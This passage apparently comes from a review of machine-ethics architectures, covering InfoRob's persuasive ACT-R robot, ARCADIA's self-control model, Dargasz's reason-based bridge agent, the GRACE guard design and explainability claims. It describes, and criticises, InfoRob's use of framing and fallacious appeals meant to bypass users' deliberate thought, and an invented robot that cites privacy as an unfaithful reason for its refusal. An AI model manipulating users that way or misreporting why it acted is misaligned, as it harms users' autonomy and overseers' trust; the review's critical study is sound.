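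At each step, InfoRob has to retrieve a fact that suits the moment. ACT-R calls its stored facts chunks and gives each chunk i an activation:

Aᵢ = Bᵢ + Σⱼ WⱼSⱼᵢ + e

Bᵢ is the base level, which reflects the chunk's past use. The sum adds support from the current goal by multiplying the weight of each goal item j, Wⱼ, by the item's association with the chunk, Sⱼᵢ. The term e is random noise. Memory returns the matching chunk with the highest activation. A rule can fire only after memory supplies the fact it needs, so activation selects rules indirectly.

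For example, the goal might contain the items "mask" and "low intention", each with a weight of 0.5. A chunk about persuading reluctant users has a base level of 0.2 and associations of 0.8 with "mask" and 1.6 with "low intention", so its activation is 0.2 + (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 1.6) = 1.4. A chunk about washing hands has a higher base level, 0.9, because InfoRob has just been discussing that topic. Its only association is 0.2 with "mask", so its activation is 0.9 + (0.5 × 0.2) = 1.0. InfoRob retrieves the first chunk and starts to argue for masks. If noise lowered the first chunk's activation by 0.3 and raised the second's by 0.2, the totals would be 1.1 and 1.2, and InfoRob would return to hand-washing. Augello and colleagues chose ACT-R partly because they wanted this kind of variation.

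InfoRob's need to argue makes it use one of three persuasive techniques, which it picks at random. The first is an appeal to the majority, which treats a claim as true because most people accept it. The second is an appeal to an authority who is famous in an unrelated field. The third is framing, in which the wording stresses what the listener stands to lose. In Augello and colleagues' example, the user still does not want to wear a mask after hearing the facts, so InfoRob uses framing, warning that without one they may infect their family and friends, "with dramatic consequences".

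InfoRob then develops a narrative need to bring the conversation to a climax. It asks the user to imagine being allergic to the mask's material, which puts the rule in conflict with the user's health. Of InfoRob's two ethical profiles, only the open-minded one leads it to suggest that someone with the allergy keep a distance and wash their hands often instead.

Augello and colleagues base this profile on virtue ethics, particularly a theory of argument that treats open-mindedness as the key virtue of someone who argues. They cite a definition of an open-minded person as someone who listens carefully, takes what others say seriously and is prepared to adopt it if necessary. In InfoRob's far simpler version, the program switches open-mindedness on or off at random at the start of each conversation. Even when it is on, InfoRob cannot come to agree with the user. It can only offer an alternative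 that its developers wrote in advance for an objection InfoRob itself raised.

The persuasive techniques also seem to conflict with the virtue. Augello and colleagues chose them because they should work through quick, automatic thinking and partly bypass the listener's deliberate control. A speaker who respected other people's reasons would presumably not try to get around them. The developers acknowledge that InfoRob cannot determine when such techniques are ethically acceptable and leave this problem for later work.

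#### The user study

The study had 63 volunteers, 23 men and 40 women, all native speakers of Italian. The researchers recruited them mainly through open Facebook groups and WhatsApp contacts, and made a particular effort to recruit people who had written negative comments about vaccines. They told participants that the purpose was to evaluate the information the robot gave. After the conversation, each participant filled in a questionnaire with scales from 1 to 10.

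Most participants already agreed with InfoRob. Only four said they disagreed with wearing a mask and seven with getting vaccinated. Only these sceptics heard the persuasive techniques, so at most 11 people were spread over three techniques. Sceptics who heard a framed argument or an appeal to authority agreed more with the corresponding statement than sceptics who did not, while those who heard an appeal to the majority agreed less. Augello and colleagues say the numbers are too low for definite conclusions, but they suggest dropping the appeal to the majority, partly because earlier research on persuasive recommendations also found it ineffective. On average, the sceptics rated the effectiveness of the whole conversation at about 5 to 5.5.

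All the participants took part in the story about the allergy, so the robot's ethical profile could affect all of them. The questionnaire asked whether taking the allergic person's perspective had helped them re-evaluate their views. Those who talked to the open-minded robot gave an average score of more than 7.5, higher than the average for the other version. Augello and colleagues conclude that storytelling makes the dialogue more persuasive only when the robot follows virtue ethics. They do not report group sizes or a significance test for the difference.

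Even with larger groups, this question could not support their conclusion. Nearly all the participants already accepted masks, so it isn't clear what a high score for "re-evaluating" means for them. Some may have become more tolerant of people who cannot wear one, which is a reasonable lesson from the story but is not the same as being persuaded to follow the rules. The researchers also did not compare each person's answers to the same statements before and after the conversation. The open-minded robot gives extra practical advice, so people may have responded to the advice without noticing any virtue in the robot.

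Participants liked the interaction, rating it 8.79 on average. They gave 7.65 to the idea that such a system could raise awareness of important issues, and 6.57 to the idea that a physical robot would help more. These ratings suggest that InfoRob was pleasant to talk to, but they are not evidence that it made good moral decisions, since a random number determined its one ethical choice before the conversation began.

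### ARCADIA: resisting a yellow key

InfoRob's needs seldom conflict, because they mostly appear one after another. People's desires often do, and someone who has decided to do the right thing may still be tempted to do something else. *Self-control on the path toward artificial moral agency* (Bello and Bridewell, 2025) models this situation with ARCADIA, an architecture built around attention and intentional action.

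In the task Hajdas describes, the agent moves through a simple grid world with a green key that it is supposed to take to its base, and it comes across a yellow key. The designers count carrying the green key as morally good and picking up the yellow one as immoral. The agent passes if it leaves the yellow key alone and takes the green one to the base.

In each ARCADIA cycle, many components work at the same time and output items, such as an object in view, a memory or a possible action. The architecture uses a set of priorities to choose one item as the focus of attention and sends it to all the components, which respond to it in the next cycle. This broadcast resembles the one in LIDA.

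An agent of this kind would resist temptation roughly as follows. It sees the yellow key, and a desire for it makes picking it up a possible action. If the agent keeps attending to the key, more and more of its processing will concern the key, and it may take it. But the agent also has an intention to deliver the green key. If it notices that taking the yellow key conflicts with this intention, it can focus on the conflict and then turn its attention back to the delivery. The intention therefore affects what the agent thinks about while it is tempted, in addition to adding weight to one option.

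Bello and Bridewell believe that self-control is the foundation for every ethical system, whether utilitarian, duty-based or virtue-based. For example, a utilitarian might conclude that they should give the money in their wallet to a friend in trouble because the friend needs it more. Someone who reasons from duties might reach the same conclusion because they promised the money, and a virtuous person might reach it out of generosity. In each case, the conclusion is useless if the person lacks the self-control to avoid spending the money on impulse.

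In an earlier article, *There Is No Agency Without Attention*, Bello and Bridewell (2017) argued that control is also necessary for responsibility. They used the case of Kenneth Parks, who drove to his in-laws' home and stabbed his mother-in-law to death, apparently while asleep. The court acquitted him because his actions were unconscious and involuntary. Parks could find his way, drive and use a knife, so he would count as an intelligent agent under the usual definitions in AI, which concern how well actions serve goals. Bello and Bridewell think he lacked the ability to consider what he was doing and veto it, and that an AI system without some equivalent of this ability isn't accountable either.

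In *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots*, Bello, Licato and Bringsjord simulated a similar loss of control using formal logic instead of ARCADIA. A simulated robot has an obligation to help injured comrades, but a virus hijacks it whenever it forms the intention to help one. The robot can give the injured human a medical kit or push him over a ledge into lava. In the first version, the virus makes it attack the human. Because the robot assumes that anyone who knows an action's effects also intends them, it must conclude that it meant both to help and to harm him. Bello and colleagues then gave the robot knowledge about which actions come from its own intentions, as well as the means to monitor and control itself, and this version foiled the hijacking. The added knowledge can therefore help a robot resist hijacking, at least by an attack that its designers had in mind.

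Bello and Bridewell distinguish three levels of control, which they illustrate with a thermostat, a deer and a person. A thermostat's response to each situation is fixed. A deer at a stream can consider what might happen, and whether it drinks or runs from a bear depends on what it notices and how far it is from safety. They place Soar at the deer's level, because a Soar agent that cannot choose between operators can stop and simulate their results. A person can also think about norms as norms and remain committed to a choice.

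Their example of thinking about norms is a hungry man who has forgotten his wallet and sees a sandwich on a shop counter. An agent like the Soar home robot would weigh the value of eating against how bad stealing is. The man can think about why taking the sandwich counts as stealing. He has no permission to take it, but paying would give him permission, so he has a new option, which is to ask to pay later. He could also question the principle of choosing whatever has the highest value, whereas an agent with this principle built in simply follows it.

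Bello and Bridewell argue that Soar agents have no awareness of the norms that guide them. This seems too strong if it means that Soar cannot reason about norms at all, because a programmer can store a norm in working memory as a fact and add rules that examine it. Their claim is more convincing for norms that exist only as built-in preferences between actions.

To stay committed, an agent also needs to know how its own attention works. Someone who wants to eat healthily can put the donuts out of sight, knowing that the sight of them would make them want one. They can also use a mental action, such as going over a shopping list to drive out a distracting thought. Both methods weaken the temptation by changing what the person perceives or thinks about, without requiring a stronger desire to be healthy.

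One could object that a robot needs no self-control if its designers give it no temptations. The washroom robot had no desire to photograph people, and its norm removed that action from its plans. The objection is quite strong for a machine that only has to behave acceptably. But Bello and Bridewell want an agent that could be accountable for what it does, and they require such an agent to be able to do otherwise. They accept that it could also break a norm deliberately, just as the hungry man may decide to steal the sandwich after all. A family choosing a robot to look after their grandmother might reasonably prefer one without that freedom.

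Still, an agent with several goals can be drawn away from one of them even without anything like a human craving. Winfield's robot abandoned each rescue for the other, although both were good. Committing to the first rescue would have helped the robot, whether or not it deserved credit for keeping that commitment.

The model with the keys falls well short of the agent in Bello and Bridewell's argument. According to Hajdas, the part that detects a conflict between actions is hard-coded, so the agent does not work out for itself that taking the yellow key would interfere with its task. This leaves out much of what makes self-control difficult, because people often give in to a temptation before they have recognised it as one. The designers also decided which key was immoral, and its colour gives the agent no reason to agree with them, whereas a person who resists taking a sandwich can say why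 taking it would be wrong.

Bello and Bridewell acknowledge that the model is simplified, incomplete and short of what they had planned. They want to use more of ARCADIA's existing components, especially those that set the priorities for attention, and to represent the agent's desires better. With a richer set of desires, the agent might want the yellow key strongly on one occasion and hardly at all on another, so its designers could measure how strong a temptation it can resist.

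## How do newer agents join learned behaviour to a separate moral module?

Like the ARCADIA agent with its hard-coded conflict, most of the earlier systems depend on moral content that somebody wrote by hand.

Writing rules by hand takes much more work as the number of situations grows. A home robot that accepts ten kinds of request in ten rooms faces a hundred combinations, or eight hundred if it must also consider whether anyone present is asleep, ill or undressed. One rule can cover many of these, but someone still has to find the exceptions. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, argue that a fixed set of rules has to capture the moral complexity of a setting before the agent starts work, and that this is hardly possible for general-purpose systems.

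Machine learning can spare developers from programming some of an agent's behaviour, such as its route to the kitchen. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, receives a number called a reward, and gradually learns a policy, which is a way of choosing actions that earns as much total reward as possible. Developers can also reward morally good outcomes and penalise bad ones, but the moral considerations then end up in the same policy as everything else. Jahn and colleagues call this the flattening problem. If the agent does something wrong, its developers can't easily tell whether it missed a duty, gave other considerations more weight or steered badly. Learning from human verdicts doesn't solve the problem either. Jahn and colleagues cite Delphi, a program that learned from 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgements and predicted such judgements accurately, but with systematic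 biases.

Newer designs therefore use a learned system to move, plan or talk, and a separate moral module, which people can read and correct, to work out what the agent may do. In an earlier version of this idea, Emery Neufeld and colleagues added a "normative supervisor" to a learning agent. The supervisor used a theorem prover to filter out actions that broke a set of rules, but the designers had to write all the rules beforehand.

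### An agent that learns reasons from corrections

Lisa Dargasz's master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, describes a "reason-based artificial moral agent" that learns its moral rules too. A reason here is a fact that counts for or against an action, such as somebody drowning. Dargasz chose reasons because people use them to make competent moral decisions without first settling which ethical theory is correct. In her view, putting morality into rewards commits the builder to judging actions by their consequences, and a fixed rule filter commits them to duty-based ethics.

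Her agent works in a small grid world, where it has to carry a package south across a river by a narrow bridge. People walk about, and some fall into the water and drown after a while unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent bumps into someone on the bridge, it may push them in.

The agent stores its moral knowledge in a reason theory, which Dargasz defines as a pair:

ℜ = ⟨<, D⟩

D is a set of default rules of the form X → φ, where X is a morally relevant fact and φ is an obligation. They are "default" rules because other rules can override them. The symbol < is a partial order, meaning a ranking that can leave some pairs of rules unranked. If δ₁ < δ₂, the second rule wins when the two clash. The bridge world needs two rules:

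δ₁: someone is on the bridge → do not push anyone into the water

δ₂: someone is in the water → rescue them as fast as possible

The obligation in δ₁ is a moral constraint that limits how the agent may make its delivery, while the obligation in δ₂ is a moral goal that replaces the delivery until the rescue is over.

#### How the agent infers an obligation

At each step, the simulated world gives the agent labels for the moral facts that are true at that moment, so the agent doesn't have to recognise a drowning person for itself. The agent then works out which pairs of obligations clash, meaning that no single next action complies with both. The background information W consists of the labels, the clashes and any general knowledge the designer has supplied.

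The agent next looks for a set of rules, S, that it can act on together. The logic comes from the philosopher John Horty. A rule is binding in S if it meets three conditions:

- It is triggered: W and the obligations in S together imply the rule's condition.
- It is not conflicted: W and the obligations in S do not imply the opposite of the rule's obligation.
- It is not defeated: no triggered rule of higher rank has an obligation that, given W, excludes this one.

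If S contains exactly the rules that are binding in it, S is a "proper scenario", and the agent may adopt it.

Suppose the agent is at the northern end of the bridge with a person directly in front of it, while someone else is drowning near the southern shore. The quickest way to the drowning person is straight ahead, so the two obligations conflict. If the agent hasn't yet learned a ranking, the set containing only δ₁ and the set containing only δ₂ are both proper scenarios. The set containing both obligations is not, because each excludes the other. The agent picks one of the two proper scenarios at random so that it doesn't stand still.

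#### How the agent enforces obligations and learns from mistakes

If the agent picks δ₁, a moral shield removes every action that might push someone. Here that removes only "down", the step onto the bridge, and the agent can still choose whichever remaining action best serves its delivery. If it picks δ₂, a network that has learned to rescue people takes control and moves the agent forward.

A "moral judge" watches the agent and reports mistakes. Suppose the agent followed δ₁ and walked left when, according to the judge, it should have gone to the rescue. The judge returns the missed obligation and the reason for it, in this case "rescue" and "someone is in the water". The agent adds the corresponding rule if it doesn't have it, and ranks that rule above every rule it has just acted on. Here the rescue rule is δ₂, so the agent records δ₁ < δ₂. The next time these rules clash, δ₂ defeats δ₁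 and only the obligation to rescue remains. The agent can start with no rules and build its whole theory from such corrections.

This procedure is easy to follow, but it depends on consistent judges. As published, the algorithm adds rankings and never removes one. If a second judge corrected the agent in the opposite direction, each rule would outrank the other. Taken literally, the definitions then imply that each rule defeats the other, so neither would bind the agent and it would be free to carry on with its delivery. Dargasz avoided this problem because her judge was a program with fixed reasons and priorities. She wants humans, possibly including ethicists, to take over the role, but leaves open who should have that authority.

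### What happened on the bridge

Dargasz trained three neural networks separately, one for deliveries, one for rescues and one to predict which action would push a person off the bridge. The shield blocks an action if the third network's risk estimate is above 0.8. After another 100 episodes with corrections from the judge, the agent had learned the two rules and the intended ranking, which puts rescue first.

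She compared it with an agent trained by a method devised by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. Their algorithm calculates how much weight moral rewards need for the best policy to put morality ahead of the delivery. The first two rows of the table compare the agents in the same world. For the next three rows, Dargasz started every run in the clash described above, gave each collision a 50 per cent chance of pushing the person into the water, and varied the chance per step that a person in the water drowns. Each row covers 1,000 runs.

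| Test | Deliveries | People pushed | Runs with someone in the water | Successful rescues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason-based agent | 1,000 | 44 | 631 | 631 |
| Reward-trained agent | 1,000 | 0 | 874 | 874 |
| Reason-based, 10% drowning risk per step | 1,000 | 456 | 1,000 | 761 |
| Reason-based, 11% drowning risk per step | 1,000 | 458 | 1,000 | 719 |
| Reason-based, 30% drowning risk per step | 1,000 | 450 | 1,000 | 413 |
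| Reason-based, larger world with three bridges | 1,000 | 40 | 577 | 568 |

In the first test, the reason-based agent pushed people only in the 44 cases where its duties clashed, as the judge had taught it. The reward-trained agent pushed nobody and still rescued everyone. It had learned to wait one step for the person on the bridge to move, which left enough time to reach the drowning person. It also learned where people would fall in and waited there, so it made more rescues than the reason-based agent, which often finished its delivery before anyone had fallen in.

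Dargasz defends putting rescue first by arguing that the judge did not know how long a person could stay afloat or whether a collision would push someone in. This is a reasonable defence of the judge, but it is less convincing for the agent's 44 pushes, because waiting one step would have avoided them. The problem is mostly the wording of δ₂, which requires the fastest possible rescue and so rules out waiting. Dargasz suggests adding a rule that requires a rescue before the person drowns and ranking it above the rule against pushing, with the original δ₂ at the bottom. The agent could then wait while there was time, but it would have to estimate how much time was left, and its reasoning doesn't yet take such estimates into account.

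The tests with random drowning expose the same limitation. At a risk of 30 per cent per step, the agent pushed 450 people and failed in most of its rescues, yet its priorities stayed the same. Dargasz counts part of this steadiness as an advantage because an agent that follows rewards can change its behaviour at a point nobody chose. Suppose a rescue earns 5 points, a push loses 1, and rushing has a 50 per cent chance of pushing someone, for an expected loss of 0.5. Ignoring the rest of the trip, the expected loss from waiting one step is 5 times the risk of drowning. A reward-following agent would therefore wait at a risk of 9 per cent, where the expected loss from waiting is 0.45, but rush at 11 per cent, where it is 0.55, although hardly anyone would see a moral difference between the two risks. There plausibly is a moral difference between 10 and 30 per cent, and Dargasz accepts that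 ignoring it is a serious limitation.

#### When the reasoning is right and the behaviour is wrong

The learned networks can fail even when the reason theory is correct. In another test, Dargasz trained the agent with a person always standing on the left of two bridges, then moved the person to the right bridge. The agent crossed the right bridge and pushed the person off 438 times in 1,000 runs. Its rule against pushing was unchanged and it recorded no clash of duties, but the network that should have blocked the step had learned to associate danger with the left bridge.

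Retraining this network stopped the pushing, but the delivery network still steered the agent towards the right bridge, and the agent reached its goal in only 586 runs. After Dargasz also retrained the delivery network, with the shield switched on, the agent delivered every time. So the two parts are not fully independent. A learned system needs to be trained under its moral constraints, or it may keep attempting actions that the moral module forbids.

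The separation still saved some work. When Dargasz moved the place where people fell in, she had to replace only the rescue network, whereas the reward-trained agent needed a recalculated moral weight and complete retraining. In the larger world, calculating that weight had not finished after two hours, so she had no reward-trained agent to test.

The judge and the agent can also apply the same duty differently. The judge treats stepping onto an occupied bridge as a violation, but the network was penalised only for actual pushes, so it learned to walk right up to people. The judge's objection had no effect because the agent already had the rule. Someone who read "do not push anyone" in the reason theory might well expect more caution than the agent shows.

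### GRACE: a governor for other agents

The bridge agent has six possible actions, and its designer can label every morally relevant fact. A language model that talks to patients can produce almost any sentence. GRACE, short for Governor for Reason-Aligned Containment, is Jahn and colleagues' proposal for applying the same kind of reasoning to agents of nearly any design. Dargasz is one of its authors. The design splits each decision into three steps:

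permitted types = moral module(observation)

proposed action = decision-making module(permitted types, observation)

executed action = guard(proposed action, permitted types, observation)

The moral module must use explicit logical reasoning. The decision-making module contains the original agent, which can be an opaque neural network. The guard checks each proposed action before the system carries it out. A moral advisor outside the system, who might be a single overseer or a committee of experts, corrects the agent in individual cases.

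The modules need a common vocabulary for actions, because people have moral reasons to protect someone's privacy but not to produce a particular string of words. GRACE uses "macro action types", descriptions such as "report a risk of harm" that can each fit many different sequences of small actions.

#### The therapy assistant

Jahn and colleagues explain the design with TherapAI, an imaginary language-model therapist, though they don't endorse the hasty use of AI in therapy. TherapAI starts with two rules, to protect private data and to follow the patient's explicit wishes, and the second outranks the first. Unlike the rules on the bridge, these have blanks, so "protect X" can apply to an address, a diagnosis or any other private information.

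A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The moral module classifies the patient's location as private and permits only actions that protect it. The decision-making module can't call for help effectively without disclosing the location, so it proposes doing nothing. The guard checks that doing nothing reveals no private data and approves it, so the patient remains in danger even though all three modules worked as designed.

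The moral advisor objects that the assistant should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module first has to find out where the mistake came from. If reporting had been among the permitted types, the fault would lie with the decision-making module and the guard. Reporting wasn't among them, so the moral module adds a third rule, that a foreseeable risk of harm should be reported, and ranks it above the protection of data.

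Later the assistant receives the same message, but with a request not to intervene. All three rules now apply. The rule to report the risk overrides the rule to protect the location, but the advisor has never ranked reporting against the patient's wishes. The moral module therefore permits both reporting and not intervening, and the decision-making module chooses between them. It may consider how well each option serves the therapy, how likely the patient is to act, and whether an intervention would work. If it proposes calling a number, the guard checks whether the call counts as reporting the risk, and may block it if the number doesn't belong to an emergency service.

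This example shows what the guard can catch, but the design leaves the hardest moral question in the case, whether to override a suicidal patient's wish, to the neural network, which is likely to be opaque. Jahn and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a neural network can take account of many details that the rules leave out. But if the network's decision was not to intervene, the guard would not block it.

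The advisor could close the gap by ranking reporting above the patient's wishes, though only after such a case had come up. The new ranking might be too broad. A heavy smoker who asked the assistant not to tell anyone would also be in foreseeable danger, and the assistant would have to report them. Somebody would need to add a narrower rule, so the search for exceptions would continue after deployment. That is still better than finding them all beforehand, unless the early mistakes do serious harm, as they may in therapy.

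The module also has to recognise the relevant facts in ordinary language. A patient who says only that they won't need next week's appointment may be in as much danger as one who states a plan for suicide, but a rule about foreseeable harm won't apply unless the system detects the danger.

#### What exists so far

Jahn and colleagues present the therapy case as a worked example and report no experiment with it. As evidence that the approach is feasible, they point to two proof-of-concept implementations by Dargasz, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. The full system was still under development in early 2026. Its developers had yet to work out how to write action types in a suitable logic and how to generate the guard automatically from them, and any mathematical guarantee would depend on that last step. They plan to measure how much performance the moral guidance costs,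 how reliably the agent follows its norms, and whether it can learn from real human advisors. The bridge tests give evidence about how reliably the agent follows its norms, but only in a world where moral facts are supplied as labels. They can't show whether it can learn from human advisors, because the judge in those tests is a program.

### Learning when to follow a rule

A moral module can also learn from experience how much weight to give to following rules and how much to weighing costs and benefits, as in the design that Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2023) presented in *A reinforcement-learning meta-control architecture based on the dual-process theory …*. Dual-process theory, as *MoralityGym* (2026) summarises it, holds that moral judgements come from both fast intuition and slower deliberation. *MoralityGym*, a benchmark for agents that act over many steps, instead puts its norms in a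 fixed order, much like the ranking on the bridge.

Take a common learning rule, which may not be the one used here. Both strategies start with a score of 0, and after each decision the agent moves the score of the strategy it used a fifth of the way towards the value of the outcome. Suppose the agent follows a rule by keeping a promise, and the outcome is worth −10. The score for following rules drops to −2, so the agent is more inclined to weigh costs and benefits next time. If it later follows a rule again and the outcome is worth 15, the score rises to 1.4 and the agent becomes more inclined to follow rules.

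Maier and colleagues tested their model in a large online experiment on how people learn to make moral decisions. They report that the results confirmed the model's predictions and that the architecture can capture this learning. In a related paper, *Metacognitive Learning from Consequences of Past Choices Shapes Moral Decision-Making*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2024) found that the effects carried over to people's later answers on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire about utilitarian attitudes. They conclude that participants had learned something about morality, not merely adapted to the task.

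These findings support the design as a model of human moral learning. Maier and colleagues also suggest that it could make AI decisions safer, but an experiment on people can't establish that. People can learn bad lessons from consequences. Someone who lies a few times without getting caught may conclude that honesty matters less than they thought, and an agent that learned the same way could too. The design also lets consequences determine how much the rules count, which a committed Kantian would object to even if the agent kept every promise.

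Dargasz's agent has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Its ranking stays the same until a judge changes it, so a run of lucky pushes could not teach it that pushing is fine. But it learned nothing from hundreds of failed rescues, which might have led an agent of the other kind to change its behaviour.

### Language-model agents with an "ethics module"

With a language model, a developer can create something called an ethics module in minutes by writing another prompt. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes agents with several such parts. An Empathy Core converts another agent's behaviour into five numbers, including ratings of how positive and how powerful that agent appears. An Ethical Resonator then produces a moral judgement of that agent, which may be approving, condemning or aimed at repairing the relationship. This judgement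 changes the first agent's perceived closeness to the other, which in turn influences its beliefs, desires and intentions.

Ji and colleagues built these agents to find out whether a social pattern would arise without anyone programming it. The pattern, which the sociologist Fei Xiaotong described in rural China, is that obligation and cooperation weaken with social distance. The researchers simulated 18 agents for 30 rounds. Two families had six members each, and the other six agents had no relatives. The agents divided the work of producing three goods and shared the output within their communities.

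As expected, when all the agents had similar skills, 34.2 per cent of their proposals about work stayed within a family and only 6.9 per cent went from one family to the other. This is a success for the sociological question, but it is doubtful as moral behaviour because a strong preference for relatives accompanied the agents' ethical judgements. The Ethical Resonator was designed to reproduce how people judge one another, not to stop an agent from acting unfairly.

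Whether the Empathy Core and the Ethical Resonator count as separate modules depends on how one defines a module. Both work through calls to the language model that runs the agent, so each is in a sense another prompt. But each has a fixed place in the sequence and produces a definite output that later steps use, which is more structure than an instruction to "consider the ethics" in a long prompt. This is still much less than GRACE requires, because people can't inspect or correct the individual rules behind a judgement, and no guard blocks actions judged to be wrong. The Resonator may also write down a reason for its verdict, but that reason may not be what produced the verdict.

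An ablation, which removes a part and runs the simulation again, gives better evidence of what the part does than its name or its position in a diagram. Ji and colleagues ran ablations with two language models and concluded that their results depend on the architecture. However, they also found that the agents settled into stable jobs regardless of these changes. Only the finer coordination between agents depended on the added parts, and they attribute it to the Empathy Core, the Ethical Resonator and the agents' sense of social identity together. To show that moral judgement in particular makes a difference, researchers would have to remove the Ethical Resonator alone and replace it with a prompt of similar length on a neutral subject. If the agents then behaved as before, the module's effect would come from the extra text rather than its moral content.

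## What do builders mean when they call these agents explainable?

A language-model agent may give a reason that played no part in its verdict. Researchers who build moral agents on cognitive architectures often claim that their agents avoid this problem, and call them explainable or transparent. They use these words to make at least four different claims, and evidence for one does not always support the others.

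### Four claims about one refusal

The most modest claim is that people can inspect the agent's steps, because it keeps a trace, a record of the rules, memories and values it used to reach a decision. A builder may also claim that the agent's explanations are faithful, meaning that they name what actually caused the decision, so changing the named cause changes the decision. A third claim is that people can understand an explanation well enough to predict what the agent will do in other situations. Finally, a builder may offer the explanation as a justification, an account of why the action was right. Some writers treat the ability to justify actions as part of being an explicit ethical agent. *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, for example, summarises Moor's explicit agents as ones that "can justify their largely autonomous actions".

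The table gives five invented accounts of what happened when the washroom robot refused to take a photograph. In all but the third, the robot says, "This is a washroom, and photographing people here would violate their privacy."

| What happened | Can someone inspect the steps? | Is the explanation faithful? | Can people predict the robot from it? | Does it justify the refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
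| A norm against photographs in washrooms ruled out the action, and the log records this | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A rule that protects the camera from damp ruled out the action, and the speech software supplied the sentence about privacy | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The washroom norm ruled out the action, but the robot says only "N14 removed A7 in C3" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The washroom norm ruled out the action, although the only person there was injured and wanted a picture for her doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
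| A neural network with no readable record ruled out the action because of the type of room | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The robot with the damp camera was right to refuse, and privacy is a good reason to refuse. But the same robot would take photographs in a dry changing room and refuse to take any in a steamy kitchen. An engineer could find the real cause in the log, or could test for it by drying the air and changing nothing else. If the robot then took the picture, the engineer would know that privacy had not caused the refusal.

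The same kind of test works on the neural network. If the engineer changes only the room and the robot's decision changes, the decision depended on the room. So an explanation can be faithful without a readable trace, but the engineer then has to guess which causes to test.

### What the builders claim, and on what evidence

*Cognitive architectures for artificial intelligence ethics* (Bickley and Torgler, 2023) argues at length for building ethical AI on cognitive architectures. Designers of an architecture have to map out how its separate functions work together, which the paper calls "ripping apart the 'black box' from within". They must also commit to assumptions about each function. If they write these assumptions down, auditors can check them and researchers can test them. This supports the claim that people can inspect the agent.

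Bickley and Torgler take their requirement for explainability from the AI researcher Pat Langley. An agent asked what it did should be able to connect its choices to norms and explain the connection in plain language. This requirement covers justification and understanding but not faithfulness. The robot with the damp camera could meet it by citing a privacy norm to explain its refusal, even though no such norm had affected its decision.

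They also point out that different people need different explanations. An engineer repairing an unethical agent first wants to know which component is at fault and then what went wrong inside it, while a member of the public may only want to know how facts about them led to the result. To make an agent's knowledge readable to more people, Bickley and Torgler suggest the event calculus, a logic for describing what happens and what is true at each moment. Two lines of a trace might then be

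Happens(visitor asks for photograph, 10:02)

HoldsAt(robot is in washroom, 10:02)

A patient reader could follow these lines without knowing the program. But Bickley and Torgler note that the event calculus is largely absent from mainstream work on cognitive architectures, so an agent built on Soar or ACT-R doesn't automatically come with such a readable record. They argue from the agents' design and don't test whether engineers or members of the public understand the explanations.

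To support the claim that architectures make moral agents more transparent, they cite a 2020 survey of artificial moral agents by Cervantes and colleagues. The survey is rather weak support for a claim about architectures because, according to Hajdas, it does not focus on them and includes only two of the nine systems he reviewed. A survey of designs also can't establish how well people understand the agents.

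In *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents*, Scheutz (2017) argued for a research programme and was more cautious about what already existed, writing that there was "currently no cognitive architecture that has even rudimentary moral or ethical competence". Hajdas cites him for the idea that an agent whose thinking resembles human thinking could give justifications that people understand. This is plausible, since people might follow an agent's reasons more easily if it used concepts like their own. But if no architecture had such competence, nobody could yet have measured how well people understood its moral justifications.

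Yilmaz and Sivaraj put "Explainable Autonomy" in the title of their paper on Cogent, the platform that decides by coherence. Their main evidence is that developers can watch an agent deliberate while the simulation runs. This shows only that developers can inspect the agent. An officer deciding whether to rely on the drone might not be able to read the same display.

None of these claims is based on a measurement of what users understood. Hajdas found only one dedicated validation among the six studies in his review that set out to build artificial moral agents. In that study, participants judged how ethical, persuasive and engaging a conversation with the storytelling robot InfoRob was. Hajdas concludes that architectures already show transparency and explainability in small implementations, but he says he did not independently verify the researchers' statements, so his conclusion mostly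 reflects the builders' optimism.

### A house that explains itself by its arguments

Some agents produce explanations directly from the reasoning that led to a decision. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) describes one that can list the arguments it accepted and rejected. The agent contains a software representative for each of its stakeholders, the people and institutions with a say in how it should behave.

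In their example, the agent is a smart home with cameras and air sensors. It detects a teenager smoking marijuana in a place where this is illegal. The house can do nothing, tell the parents, or alert the police as well. Its stakeholders are the family, the manufacturer and the legal system, and each supplies norms that serve certain values. The house combines these norms with its observations to form five arguments:

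- A, from the parents: smoking marijuana is bad behaviour, parents should hear about bad behaviour, and once they know, nobody should alert the police.
- B, from the law: a minor who smokes marijuana is breaking the law, so the house should alert the police.
- C, from the manufacturer: the company should do good to its customers, so the house should not report them unless the law requires it.
- D, from the child: smoking for a medical purpose does not count as illegal behaviour.
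- E, from the house's observations: this smoking is recreational.

A and C conflict with B because they reach the opposite conclusion. D attacks B's step from smoking to illegality, and E attacks D's assumption that the purpose is medical. The house looks for sets of arguments that contain no conflict and counter every attack from outside, and it makes each set as large as possible. Two sets qualify. B and E lead the house to call the police, while A, C and E lead it to leave the matter to the parents.

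To choose between them, the house uses a ranking of values. From highest to lowest, it runs legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, the good of consumers, health. Liao and colleagues propose several ways of comparing sets of values, including one they call the democratic principle:

V₁ is at least as good as V₂ if, for every value in V₂, V₁ contains one that ranks at least as high.

The set with B includes legality, which outranks everything in the other set, so the house calls the police.

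When asked why, the house can reply that it accepted B because it had rejected all of B's attackers: D because E defeats it, and A and C because B defeats them. The part about D is informative, but the part about A and C is circular, because the house could just as well have accepted A and rejected B on the grounds that A defeats B. The ranking decided between the two sets, and Liao and colleagues rightly include that choice in the explanation. That part passes the test for faithfulness, because if the designers moved responsibility above legality, the house would choose the set with A and C and tell only the parents.

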